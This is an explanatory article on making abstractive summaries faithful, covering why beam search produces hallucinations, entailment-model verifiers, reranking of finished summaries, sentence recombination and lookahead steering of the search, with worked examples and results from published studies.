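# Steering beam search with entailment models to make summaries faithful

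## What is an unfaithful summary, and why does beam search produce one?

Automatic summarisation turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Language models write fluent summaries, but these sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that the document contradicts or does not support. One family of remedies, called steering, acts while the model is still writing the summary. A second model, the verifier, scores the text so far against the document, and its scores help decide which continuations to keep. Steering is usually applied to beam search, which looks for a probable text word by word, and the verifier is usually an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

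### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful when the source document supports every statement in it. The summary can paraphrase the document or state what a reader could infer from it. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the statements are true. If a newspaper article gives the wrong year for an election, a summary that repeats that year is still faithful, while one that silently corrects it is not.

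Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give examples from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One summarisation system said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The article contradicts this, since Goldsmith had won only a party vote and Boris Johnson was still mayor. Another system's summary placed the contest in 2016. The year is correct but appears nowhere in the article, so the statement is only unsupported. The BBC journalist's one-sentence summary also included the year.

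Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside it. This distinction differs slightly from the one between contradicted and unsupported statements. For example, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from a third system, is intrinsic because both the name and the office occur in the article, but the claim that Khan had held the post is only unsupported by the article, not contradicted.

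Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues defend additions that are correct and improve the summary, as when a good match report draws on knowledge of the game. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous, which weakens the practical case for allowing additions. A verifier that receives only the document and the summary also has little basis for telling a true addition from a false one. Such a verifier applies a stricter standard, under which "2016" is an error.

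Even people can find it hard to judge whether a summary is faithful when it includes an inference from the text. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical text about allergic reactions to bee and wasp stings, some of them fatal, and a summary sentence that adds that many people keenly avoid bees. Annotators often disagreed about whether the text supports that.

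### How often current models hallucinate

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs a widely used public leaderboard. The version launched in late 2025 has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles from law, medicine, finance and other fields, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Rates were generally higher for long articles and for technically complex ones.

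Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the fifteen best models on the leaderboard, most of them between 4% and 5%. No model from OpenAI or Anthropic is among the fifteen. Stanford HAI describes the documents as news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but its figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is again 3.3%, which suggests that the documents came from Vectara's newer, harder collection. All these rates are estimates by an automatic detector, and a rate of 10% means that it rejected one summary in ten, not one statement in ten.

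Giving a model the source text therefore does not guarantee a faithful summary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also found that models given the relevant text still frequently contradict it or add material it does not support. In specialised fields, unsupported additions seem to be the main kind of error. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. In the resulting 1,800 summaries, unsupported claims were the main failure of all three models.

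### Writing one token at a time

The language model that writes the summary, here called the generator, produces it token by token. At each step it takes in the document and the prefix, meaning the part of the summary written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole summary is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

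Here x is the document and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the summary. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, which gives the same ranking and avoids extremely small numbers.

No term in this formula measures whether the document supports the summary. The document affects the result only through the token probabilities, and how well these reflect the document depends on training. Maynez and colleagues point out that most summarisers of the time were trained to maximise the probability of human-written reference summaries, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

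A natural aim is to output the summary with the highest probability. Checking every possible summary is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of only twenty tokens. Greedy decoding, the shortcut that needs the least computation, takes the most probable token at every step and never revises its choices. Beam search is a compromise that keeps a small fixed number of prefixes, called the beam width, B. King and colleagues describe the standard procedure as follows.

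1. Start with an empty summary.
2. Extend every prefix in the beam by every token in the vocabulary. With a width of 6 and 50,000 tokens, this makes 300,000 candidates.
3. Score each candidate by its probability under the generator, from the first token to the newest.
4. Set aside high-scoring candidates that end in the end-of-text marker as finished summaries. Of the rest, keep the best B and discard all others.
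5. Repeat from the second step until there are B finished summaries.
6. Rescore the finished summaries with a correction for length, because every added token lowers the product and would otherwise favour short texts. Output the best one.

Discarding is permanent. A prefix that falls outside the best B at one step cannot return later, however well it would have gone on.

### A worked example

*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a summary that begins "Former goalkeeper". The next token should be the player's first name. Suppose that the generator assigns the invented probabilities below, that the remaining 0.05 is spread thinly over other tokens, and that no other prefix in the beam is probable enough to compete.

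| Next token | Probability | Supported by the source? | Kept at width 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | 0.50 | no | yes |
| Roy | 0.30 | no | yes |
| Nicky | 0.15 | yes | no |

Beam search with a width of 2 keeps "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" and "Former goalkeeper Roy", so every summary it can produce from there names the wrong man.

Beam search can drop the faithful prefix even when the generator would have ranked it first one token later. Suppose the source contains Nicky's surname, so the generator would give it a probability of 0.90 after "Nicky", while the best surname would get 0.20 after "Jeremy" and 0.25 after "Roy". The full names then have probabilities of 0.135 for Nicky, 0.10 for Jeremy and 0.075 for Roy. A beam of width 3 would have found the faithful name.

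A wider beam does not always help. If the best surname after "Jeremy" had a probability of 0.60, the full name would have a probability of 0.30, and a wider beam would still rank it above Nicky's. Other ways of choosing tokens can cause the same problem. Many chat systems draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, and a generator that did this with the probabilities in the table would write "Nicky" only 15% of the time.

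### Why likelihood favours guesses

The problem is more serious when the most probable summary is itself unfaithful, and King and colleagues offer an account of how this happens. They studied BART, a summarisation model from 2020, after training on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. One article is about a footballer named Graham who has left Hibernian for Cheltenham Town. His first name, position and transfer fee appear nowhere in the article, but the journalist's summary includes all three (Brian, striker, free transfer). BART's summary had almost the same form, but in it Cheltenham signed "Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham on loan until the end of the season". The article does not support that first name or position, and the loan contradicts the two-year contract mentioned in its opening sentence.

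The errors follow a pattern in the training data. In a sample of 43 XSum summaries of player signings, all gave the player's full name, 88% gave his position and 78% gave the length of the deal, often without support in the article. A model trained to assign high probability to such summaries learns to include these details whether or not the article contains them.

King and colleagues make the argument precise. Let F be a field, meaning a typical piece of information such as the player's position, and let P(F = f | x) be the total probability of all summaries of document x in which the field has the value f. The value ∅ means that the summary leaves the field out. They assume that if one value is more probable than another, the most probable summary with that value is also more probable. A generator that maximises likelihood therefore outputs whichever value has the highest P(F = f | x),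 including ∅, so it omits the position only if omission is more probable than every individual guess.

Leaving the position out is seldom the most probable option. About 12% of the summaries in the sample did so. Suppose that the generator also gives omission 12% and, using invented figures, divides the other 88% into 35% for midfielder, 25% for striker, 20% for defender and 8% for goalkeeper. The most probable summary then contains "midfielder", even though the generator's own probabilities imply that the player is probably not a midfielder. A careful writer who did not know the position would leave it out, but the generator's probability of omission reflects how often it was left out by writers who usually did know.

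Several observations fit this account. BART's summaries of signings named the most common positions even more often than the training summaries did, as expected if the model falls back on frequent values when the article doesn't indicate which to use. BART favoured frequent phrases in the same way across its XSum summaries as a whole. King and colleagues also wrote a three-sentence report of a fatal fire and gave BART nine versions of it, with made-up places and different types of building. All nine summaries invented something about the location, and eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital, which are common in news of fires but were not in the report.

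King and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture and say that hallucination is probably more complicated. For instance, BART did not always output the most common position, and they suspect that it had also learned accidental associations between words in articles and words in summaries. Their evidence comes from one model trained on pairs of articles and summaries. The mechanism may matter less in a current chat model that follows an instruction to use only the given passage, because it was trained differently, but the hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard show that the instruction alone is not enough.

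Steering also has a limit, because the search can only keep a supported token if the model gives one enough probability. In the goalkeeper example, a supported token had a probability of 0.15. But XSum summaries always give a first name, so where the article had "Mr Graham", BART could produce almost nothing but a first name. King and colleagues built a decoding method that blocks apparently unsupported tokens, and in such places they had to insert "Mr" or "Ms" by a fixed rule.

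### XSum and CNN/DM

Most experiments on steering use two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, each with the journalist's introductory sentence as its reference summary, the human-written text used as the standard for a good summary. CNN/DM has articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and its references are several sentences long, taken from bullet points the newsrooms published with the articles. The CNN/DM references are largely extractive, meaning that they reuse the article's wording, while the XSum references are abstractive, meaning that they rephrase it. King and colleagues measured this difference and also checked twenty summaries from each collection by hand for words the article didn't support.

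| Reference summaries | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Single words absent from the article | 49.9% | 17.2% |
| Two-word sequences absent from the article | 89.7% | 58.4% |
| Words without support, checked by hand | 17.8% | 1.6% |

A summary can use new wording and still be faithful, and much of the gap in the first two rows is paraphrase. The last row shows actual unfaithfulness. Nearly one word in five of the XSum references had no direct support, although twenty summaries is a small sample.

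Maynez and colleagues conducted the larger study of XSum. They took 500 of its articles and collected five summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported passages in every summary. More than 70% of these single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. Later papers often cite this figure as the rate for the references. The references do contain hallucinations, as the "2016" in the Goldsmith summary shows, and King and colleagues trace the models' guesses to this defect. The defect also makes XSum a severe test, because a model trained on it produces more hallucinations for a method to remove than a model trained on CNN/DM does.

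### Entailment models

A text entails a statement if the statement follows from the text. Predicting entailment is a standard language-processing task called natural language inference (NLI). An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. For summarisation, the premise is the source document and the hypothesis is the summary or one sentence of it.

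Many NLI models classify a hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or neutral, where neutral means that the premise neither supports it nor rules it out. The mayor "Nigel Goldsmith" would be a contradiction, and the year 2016 would be neutral. Both are unfaithful, so a verifier needs only two classes. Harary and colleagues train a language model to output the token "1" if the source entails the hypothesis and "0" if it does not. The probability of "1" is the entailment score, and a score above 0.5 counts as entailed.

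An entailment model estimates whether the article supports a summary, which the generator's probability does not measure. In the goalkeeper example, the generator ranks "Jeremy" higher because the name is a likely continuation. An entailment model that compares a finished sentence about Jeremy with an article about Nicky should give it a low score, however natural the sentence is. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores followed human judgements of faithfulness more closely than measures of similarity to a reference did, and they suggested using entailment as a criterion in training and decoding. Applying it during beam search is difficult because standard NLI models are trained on complete sentences, and a beam is full of incomplete ones.

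### The metrics

Six automatic measures recur in the experiments.

- ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference summary. It measures likeness to a human text and makes no comparison with the source.
- FactCC is a classifier that labels a summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the source.
- DAE, short for dependency arc entailment, splits a summary into grammatical links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject, and tests whether the source entails each link.
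- QuestEval generates questions from the source and from the summary and checks how far the two texts yield the same answers.
- BS-Fact takes BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's numerical representations of their words, and applies it to the summary and the source instead of the summary and the reference.
- MiniCheck is a small model, with 770 million parameters in the version that Harary and colleagues use, that estimates whether a source supports a given sentence.

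*Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) still reports ROUGE, FactCC and MiniCheck scores on CNN/DM. FactCC, DAE and MiniCheck measure much the same thing as the entailment models that steer the search, so a steered summary may score well on them partly because the metric and the verifier make the same mistakes.

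## How far does choosing among finished summaries go?

The simplest way to use a verifier is to rerank the summaries that beam search produces, without changing the search itself. Beam search ends with several finished summaries and normally outputs the most probable one. Reranking instead outputs the one the verifier scores highest. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to do this with entailment models, and their results were mostly discouraging. Later verifiers do better, but they can still only choose among the summaries the search has produced.

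### Scoring a whole summary

Standard NLI datasets pair one sentence with another, while a summary and its source have many sentences each. Falke and colleagues therefore compare every summary sentence with every source sentence. For a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ and a source document D, the score is

σ(S) = (1/n) × [max N(d, s₁) + max N(d, s₂) + … + max N(d, sₙ)]

Here N(d, s) is the probability, according to the entailment model, that the source sentence d entails the summary sentence s, and each maximum runs over all sentences d in D. The formula takes the maximum because one supporting source sentence is enough. It then averages over the summary's sentences because each one needs support. *TRUE* (2022) describes a version of SummaC, a later metric for summary consistency, that uses the same rule.

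Both steps lose information. A summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two source sentences can score low against each of them, because neither entails it alone. Averaging can also hide a hallucination. Suppose one summary has sentence scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, and another has 0.65 three times. The first is chosen, with an average of 0.67 against 0.65, although one of its sentences is almost certainly unsupported.

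Taking the lowest score instead of the average would fit the definition of faithfulness better, but the result would then depend on a single prediction, which may be wrong. Goyal and Durrett (2020) introduced the DAE metric in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*. They tried scoring a sentence by the minimum over its grammatical links, but found this very unstable and used the average.

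### The 2019 experiment

Falke and colleagues first measured how often summarisers of the time made mistakes. Crowd workers checked 100 CNN/DM summaries from each of three systems against the articles. A summary counted as incorrect if at least one of its sentences was unfaithful. Two of the systems produced incorrect summaries for 25% and 26% of the articles, while an older system that copied more of the source's wording produced them for 8%.

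For the reranking experiment, Falke and colleagues used Chen and Bansal's 2018 system, the one with the 26% error rate. They chose it because its variant of beam search produces more varied candidates, and reranking needs at least one correct candidate. They took 200 articles from the CNN/DM validation set, sampled five candidates per article from a beam of width 100, and had crowd workers label all 1,000 summaries. For 107 articles, the five candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. For the other 93, all five had the same label, so no reranker could have changed the outcome.

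The verifiers were five NLI models trained on SNLI or MultiNLI, two large collections of labelled sentence pairs. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained language model that Falke and colleagues trained further on MultiNLI. The table shows how often an incorrect summary ranked first for the 107 articles, and how many articles changed from an incorrect to a correct first choice or the reverse.

| Verifier | Incorrect summary first | Articles improved | Articles worsened |
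|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search order) | 42.1% | | |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Only BERT made a clear difference, and even with BERT two thirds of the errors remained, although each of these articles had a correct candidate summary. A model's accuracy on NLI test sets was a poor predictor of how well it ranked summaries. SSE was more accurate than InferSent on MultiNLI (73.7% against 70.3%) but made the summaries worse, while InferSent made them slightly better.

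Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to rerank summaries of 100 test articles, this time choosing among all 100 candidates in the beam. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. They did not have the BERT model available for this evaluation, so they did not check its good validation result in the same way.

The rise is weak evidence of harm, because ESIM corrected 11 summaries and spoiled 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the test shows no sign of a benefit either, and the larger pool of candidates may have contributed to this result. Suppose a verifier overrates 5% of unfaithful summaries so badly that they beat every faithful one, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that an unfaithful summary wins is then about 19% with four unfaithful candidates and over 99% with 99. Real mistakes are not independent, since candidates from one beam resemble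 each other, but a longer list still gives an unreliable verifier more chances to make a mistake.

### Why the entailment models failed

Falke and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is domain shift, since SNLI and MultiNLI contain little text like the news articles in CNN/DM. The other is that NLI models tend to rely on shortcuts, especially word overlap, so they give a high score to a hypothesis made of words from the premise, whatever it means.

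In one of their examples of the second problem, an article reported that the house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. In an incorrect summary sentence, the home "was built for inspection". Nearly all the sentence's words come from the article, and all five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. Only BERT gave the correct alternative a higher probability, 99% against 96%.

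Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) propose premise length as a further reason in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*. Premises in MultiNLI average 22 words, while the articles in the reranking data average 738. To judge a summary against a whole article, a model has to follow pronouns and connect events across sentences, and single-sentence premises provide little training for this.

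### Later scores on the sentence pairs

Falke and colleagues also built a simpler test from the same labelled data. It has 373 source sentences from CNN/DM articles, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence about the same content. A verifier must score the correct sentence higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Crowd workers chose correctly in 83.9% of the pairs, and ESIM, the best of the five NLI models, did so in 67.6%.

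The test became a common benchmark for verifiers. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tried QAGS, which generates questions from the summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, added training data from ANLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to mislead NLI models. Mishra and colleagues converted RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, into entailment examples. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, asked ChatGPT which of the two sentences was more consistent with the source. RoBERTa and ELECTRA in the table below are successors of BERT.

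| Verifier | Pairs ranked correctly | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 64.1% | Falke and colleagues |
| ESIM, trained on SNLI | 67.6% | Falke and colleagues |
| FactCC | 70.0% | Wang, Cho and Lewis |
| QAGS | 72.1% | Wang, Cho and Lewis |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI again | 72.3% | Goyal and Durrett |
| Share of grammatical links also in the source | 74.8% | Goyal and Durrett |
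| ELECTRA, trained on MultiNLI | 82.0% | Goyal and Durrett |
| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI and ANLI | 82.6% | Barrantes and Herudek |
| DAE | 83.6% | Goyal and Durrett |
| Crowd workers | 83.9% | Falke and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 85.2% | Luo and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, trained on converted RACE | 86.6% | Mishra and colleagues |

By 2020, verifiers had roughly reached the level of the crowd workers. The differences at the top are small, with ChatGPT ahead of DAE by six pairs. Part of the early failure was probably due to implementation, because Goyal and Durrett got 72.3% from the same kind of BERT model that had scored 64.1%, and Barrantes and Herudek got 71.3%.

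The test is also narrow. Most of its sentences nearly copy the source and differ from it in a detail. This helps explain why counting shared grammatical links, without a trained entailment model, beat all five of the original NLI models. Such a count would be less useful for XSum, where a faithful summary often shares few links with its source.

Even in this test, general skill at NLI didn't ensure good ranking. Goyal and Durrett tracked an ELECTRA model as it trained on MultiNLI and found that its accuracy on that dataset rose steadily, while its accuracy on the 373 pairs went up and down.

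Luo and colleagues report an example that favours reranking. An article said that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income, and a summary sentence left out "half of". ChatGPT accepted this sentence when judging it alone, but chose the correct version when given both. Comparing two candidates can reveal an error that is easy to miss in one. A verifier that scores each candidate separately, as in the formula above, doesn't make this comparison.

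### From sentence pairs back to whole summaries

A model that scores well on sentence pairs can still do poorly on the original task, which is to put a correct summary first for each of the 107 articles. Beam search's own order did this for 57.9% of the articles, and Falke's BERT did it for 72.0%. Mishra and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI that ranked 81.8% of the sentence pairs correctly. With the whole article as the premise, it put a correct summary first for only 49.5% of the articles, which is worse than keeping beam search's order. Splitting the article into sentences raised this to 66.4%. Their best model, trained on RACE, reached 75.7% with the whole article, four articles more than Falke's BERT in 2019.

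In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) addressed the mismatch in the training data directly. They trained a model to insert errors into human-written summaries, then used the altered and original summaries, each paired with its full article, as additional NLI examples. The resulting verifier ranked a correct summary first for 72.9% of the articles, compared with 51.4% for an otherwise similar model trained without the new examples. The right training data therefore makes a large difference to a verifier that reads whole articles, but the best of these models still chose an incorrect summary in about a quarter of cases, even though a correct one was available.

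### Ranking with several metrics at once

In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked candidates with faithfulness metrics instead, because the NLI models had failed. They used BART to generate ten candidates per article with a beam of width 10, on both XSum and CNN/DM.

Ranking by a single metric mostly improved that metric. On XSum, choosing the candidate with the best FactCC score raised the FactCC result from 23.0 to 41.9, but the share of summaries in which DAE found an error stayed at 63.5%, and QuestEval did not improve either. Wan and colleagues therefore combined four metrics by linear regression, which they fitted to human judgements of faithfulness:

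score = 0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval − 1.91

DAE has a negative weight because it counts errors. The weights don't show directly how much each metric matters. BS-Fact, for example, has the largest weight, but its values differ little between summaries. The composite matched a separate set of human judgements better than any single metric did, but still only roughly, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.30 for the best single metric.

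The next table gives the results. Its last column shows the highest value that any choice among the same ten candidates could reach on that row's metric, obtained by ranking them on that metric alone.

| Collection and metric | Most probable candidate | Chosen by the composite | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: FactCC | 23.0 | 40.1 | 41.9 |
| XSum: DAE errors (lower is better) | 63.5 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
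| XSum: QuestEval | 37.1 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| XSum: BS-Fact | 89.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| CNN/DM: FactCC | 84.2 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| CNN/DM: DAE errors (lower is better) | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| CNN/DM: QuestEval | 60.0 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| CNN/DM: BS-Fact | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

Reranking improved all four metrics on both collections. Some improvement was to be expected, because the composite used to choose the summaries consists of these same metrics. Human raters, who had no part in the selection, found 49.5% of the reranked XSum summaries free of factual errors, compared with 43.5% for ordinary beam search. Similarity to the reference summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, fell slightly on XSum, from 37.1 to 36.4, and hardly changed on CNN/DM.

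Wan and colleagues also varied the beam width and compared the most probable candidate with the best one in the beam. As the beam widened, the best candidate's score rose on every metric, while the most probable candidate's score improved only slightly. On XSum, DAE detected an error in 64.6% of the most probable candidates at width 2 and in 63.5% at width 10. On CNN/DM, the rate fell more, from 5.8% to 3.3%.

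Wider beams contain better summaries that a reranker can select even when the generator doesn't rank them first. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the highest of ten imperfect scores tends to exceed the highest of two even when the summaries are equally faithful. Some of the apparent improvement is therefore measurement error.

### The limits of the candidate pool

The last column of the table also shows that a better ranker could gain little on these metrics. On XSum, the composite reduced DAE errors to 51.5%, and the best possible choice would have reduced them only to 50.8%, because DAE found an error in all ten candidates for about half of the articles. DAE makes mistakes too, but if it is roughly right, even a perfect reranker could not remove most of the remaining hallucinations.

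The cause is that beam search selects the ten finished summaries by probability alone. If it drops the faithful prefix early, as in the example of the goalkeeper's name, every candidate continues an unfaithful one. The candidates also often start from the same few prefixes and differ only in a late word or phrase, so they share any error made before they branched. If the generator has learned to always supply a detail such as a first name, the candidates may at best differ in which detail they invent.

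A much wider beam makes the pool more varied, but it requires more computation and, as the 2019 test suggests, gives a weak verifier more chances to choose badly. Drawing tokens at random also adds variety but lowers the average quality. When Wan and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones, DAE found errors in 76.2% of the XSum summaries, compared with 63.5% for beam search. On CNN/DM, the rates were 21.6% and 3.3%. A reranker that starts from such samples has to offset these extra errors before it can improve on beam search.

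### Recombining sentences

A pool goes further if the selector can take it apart. In their 2026 work, Wang and colleagues generate several summaries of a document, split them into sentences, remove duplicates and assemble a new summary from the best sentences. Each sentence i gets a value uᵢ, a weighted sum of how well it covers the source and how probably the source supports it. In the general form of the method, the selector then looks for the set of at most B sentences that maximises

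(sum of uᵢ over the chosen sentences) − α × (sum of Rᵢⱼ over the chosen pairs)

where Rᵢⱼ measures how much sentences i and j repeat each other and α sets the penalty for repetition. The main experiments use a related criterion that also rewards variety. Finally, the program puts the sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

This provides many more options. A reranker given four summaries of three different sentences each can choose among only four summaries, but those twelve sentences can form 220 sets of three. If one sentence in a summary is hallucinated, the others can still be used.

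With BART on CNN/DM, recombination raised FactCC from 75.9 to 79.9 and MiniCheck from 95.0 to 97.7. With Llama-3-8B, a general-purpose language model, MiniCheck rose from 76.0 to 87.6. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, fell sharply, from 30.7 to 26.2 for BART and from 24.2 to 16.4 for Llama. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, annotators preferred the recombined summary 61 times and the directly generated one 26 times. They rated the recombined summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 against 4.03 out of 5) and very slightly lower for coherence. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the study could not measure agreement between annotators.

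These comparisons are mainly with single generated summaries. The experiment also includes rerankers that choose a whole summary, such as SimCLS and SummaReranker, but Wan and colleagues say earlier work on reranking summaries focused mainly on informativeness, not faithfulness. So it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recombining sentences and how much simply from choosing by faithfulness.

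Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection cannot recover facts the generator left out, and that systematic hallucinations in the candidate pool limit what it can achieve. The method also cannot recombine sentences when each summary has only one, as in XSum, the dataset where hallucinations are most common.

### What reranking does not need

People continue to use reranking because it needs only the text of several outputs for the same document. Goyal and Durrett point out that their verifier can therefore rank the output of any generator without retraining it. Steering has to intervene in the search and usually needs the generator's logits, the raw scores it gives to candidate tokens before they become probabilities. Many commercial models don't provide all of these scores.

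The verifier can even be a prompt. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model a document and three finished summaries. The model scores each summary for faithfulness and coverage (weighted 0.35 each) and for coherence and concision (0.15 each), then returns the highest-scoring one verbatim. With these weights, a less faithful summary can still score highest if it covers more of the document, so a user who cares mainly about hallucinations would have to change the weights.

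Reranking also calls the verifier only once per candidate, not at every search step, which keeps the added running time low. Because the summaries are already finished, the verifier never has to score an incomplete sentence.

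## How can a verifier score a summary by completing it first?

A reranker cannot recover a faithful prefix that beam search dropped partway through. To save it, the verifier has to score candidates during the search, while they still break off mid-sentence. The earliest methods handled this with lookahead. At each step, the generator provisionally completes every candidate prefix, the verifier scores the completed text, and the search assigns that score to the prefix. The search then discards the completions and moves on to the next token.

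### Why prefixes seemed unsuitable

Many prefixes, such as "Former goalkeeper", don't yet contain a claim that an article could support or contradict. Others look like complete claims but aren't. "The bank will close its London office" may continue with "if the merger fails", so an entailment model that treats the prefix as a whole sentence could reject the start of a faithful summary.

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, were, to their knowledge, the first to use NLI during decoding. They completed the prefixes because NLI models are trained on complete sentences. Wan and colleagues gave a similar reason and tested it by using their own scorer, BS-Fact, to score only the prefix in one version of greedy decoding and a full completion in another. The table shows the percentage of the resulting summaries in which DAE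 found an error.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 65.4 | 8.2 |
| BS-Fact scores the prefix | 64.1 | 8.2 |
| BS-Fact scores the completion | 60.5 | 5.7 |

Scoring the prefix alone brought almost no improvement. But BS-Fact measures similarity, so this test doesn't show how well an entailment model would score prefixes, especially one trained on them.

### Sridhar and Visser's algorithm

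In their experiments, Sridhar and Visser generate summaries with BART-base, a small version of BART, trained separately on XSum and on CNN/DM. With a beam of width B, each step of the search works as follows.

1. For every prefix in the beam, take the 2B next tokens with the highest probability under the generator.
2. If the prefix is longer than a set minimum, complete each of its extensions greedily to the end of the summary.
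3. Give the NLI model the article as the premise and the completed summary as the hypothesis. Its output is the entailment probability.
4. Average the entailment probability with the probability of the new token.
5. Add the result to the prefix's running total, and keep the B extended prefixes with the highest totals.

The search sets finished summaries aside as they appear and stops when it has B of them. The average in the fourth step is

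P_weighted = (1 − α) × P_token + α × P_entail

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the verifier. At α = 0 the entailment score has no influence. The pseudocode in the paper has the two weights the other way round, but the equation agrees with the rest of the text, which recommends a higher α where faithfulness matters more.

In the goalkeeper example, suppose the completions with the unsupported names Jeremy and Roy each get an entailment probability of 0.05, and the completion with the correct name, Nicky, gets 0.90.

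| Next token | P_token | P_entail | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Roy | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Nicky | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A beam of width 2 drops Nicky at α = 0, keeps it in second place at α = 0.2, and ranks it first at α = 0.8. Every later completion still contains the name, so the verifier scores it again at each step, and a wrong name keeps lowering its prefix's score.

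Sridhar and Visser found that the greedy completions tended to use similar words whatever the prefix contained, and a verifier can't separate candidates whose completions are nearly the same. The minimum length in the second step is one response to this problem, since short prefixes are the most likely to get similar completions and often contain no names or other details to check. But "Former goalkeeper" is only two words long, so with a minimum of two or more, the generator alone would choose the name. The verifier could then help only if "Nicky" stayed in the beam until the prefix was long enough.

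The other response changes the generator's attention, which determines how much each source word influences the next token. Sridhar and Visser calculate how far each source word is from the prefix's words, using cosine distance, which is small for words with similar numerical representations. One version hides source words that fail a relevance threshold, which encourages copying and suits extractive summaries. Another version, for abstractive summaries, keeps all the words but divides each one's attention by its distance, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two source words have equal attention and their distances are 0.2 and 0.8, their shares become 80% and 20%. The completion should then draw on the part of the article that the prefix is about.

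### The Venus Williams example

Sridhar and Visser illustrate the method with an XSum article about a car crash in Florida in June 2017. The tennis player Venus Williams was driving one of the cars, and a 78-year-old passenger in the other later died. With ordinary beam search of width 5, BART produced five summaries that differed only in their last few words, and in all five Williams "has died in a car crash in Florida". No reranker could have corrected this, because none of the five candidates was faithful.

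With steering, the summaries no longer included the false claim of a death. Sridhar and Visser count all the summaries at α = 0.2 and α = 0.8 as factually consistent. Readers can check this against the BBC report, which RNZ republished as *Venus Williams involved in fatal car crash* (2017).

| Claim about Williams | Summaries at α = 0 | At α = 0.2 | At α = 0.8 | Supported by the article? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
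| She died in the crash | 5 | 0 | 0 | no |
| She was at fault, according to police or reports | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| She was under investigation over the man's death | 0 | 2 | 1 | nearly |
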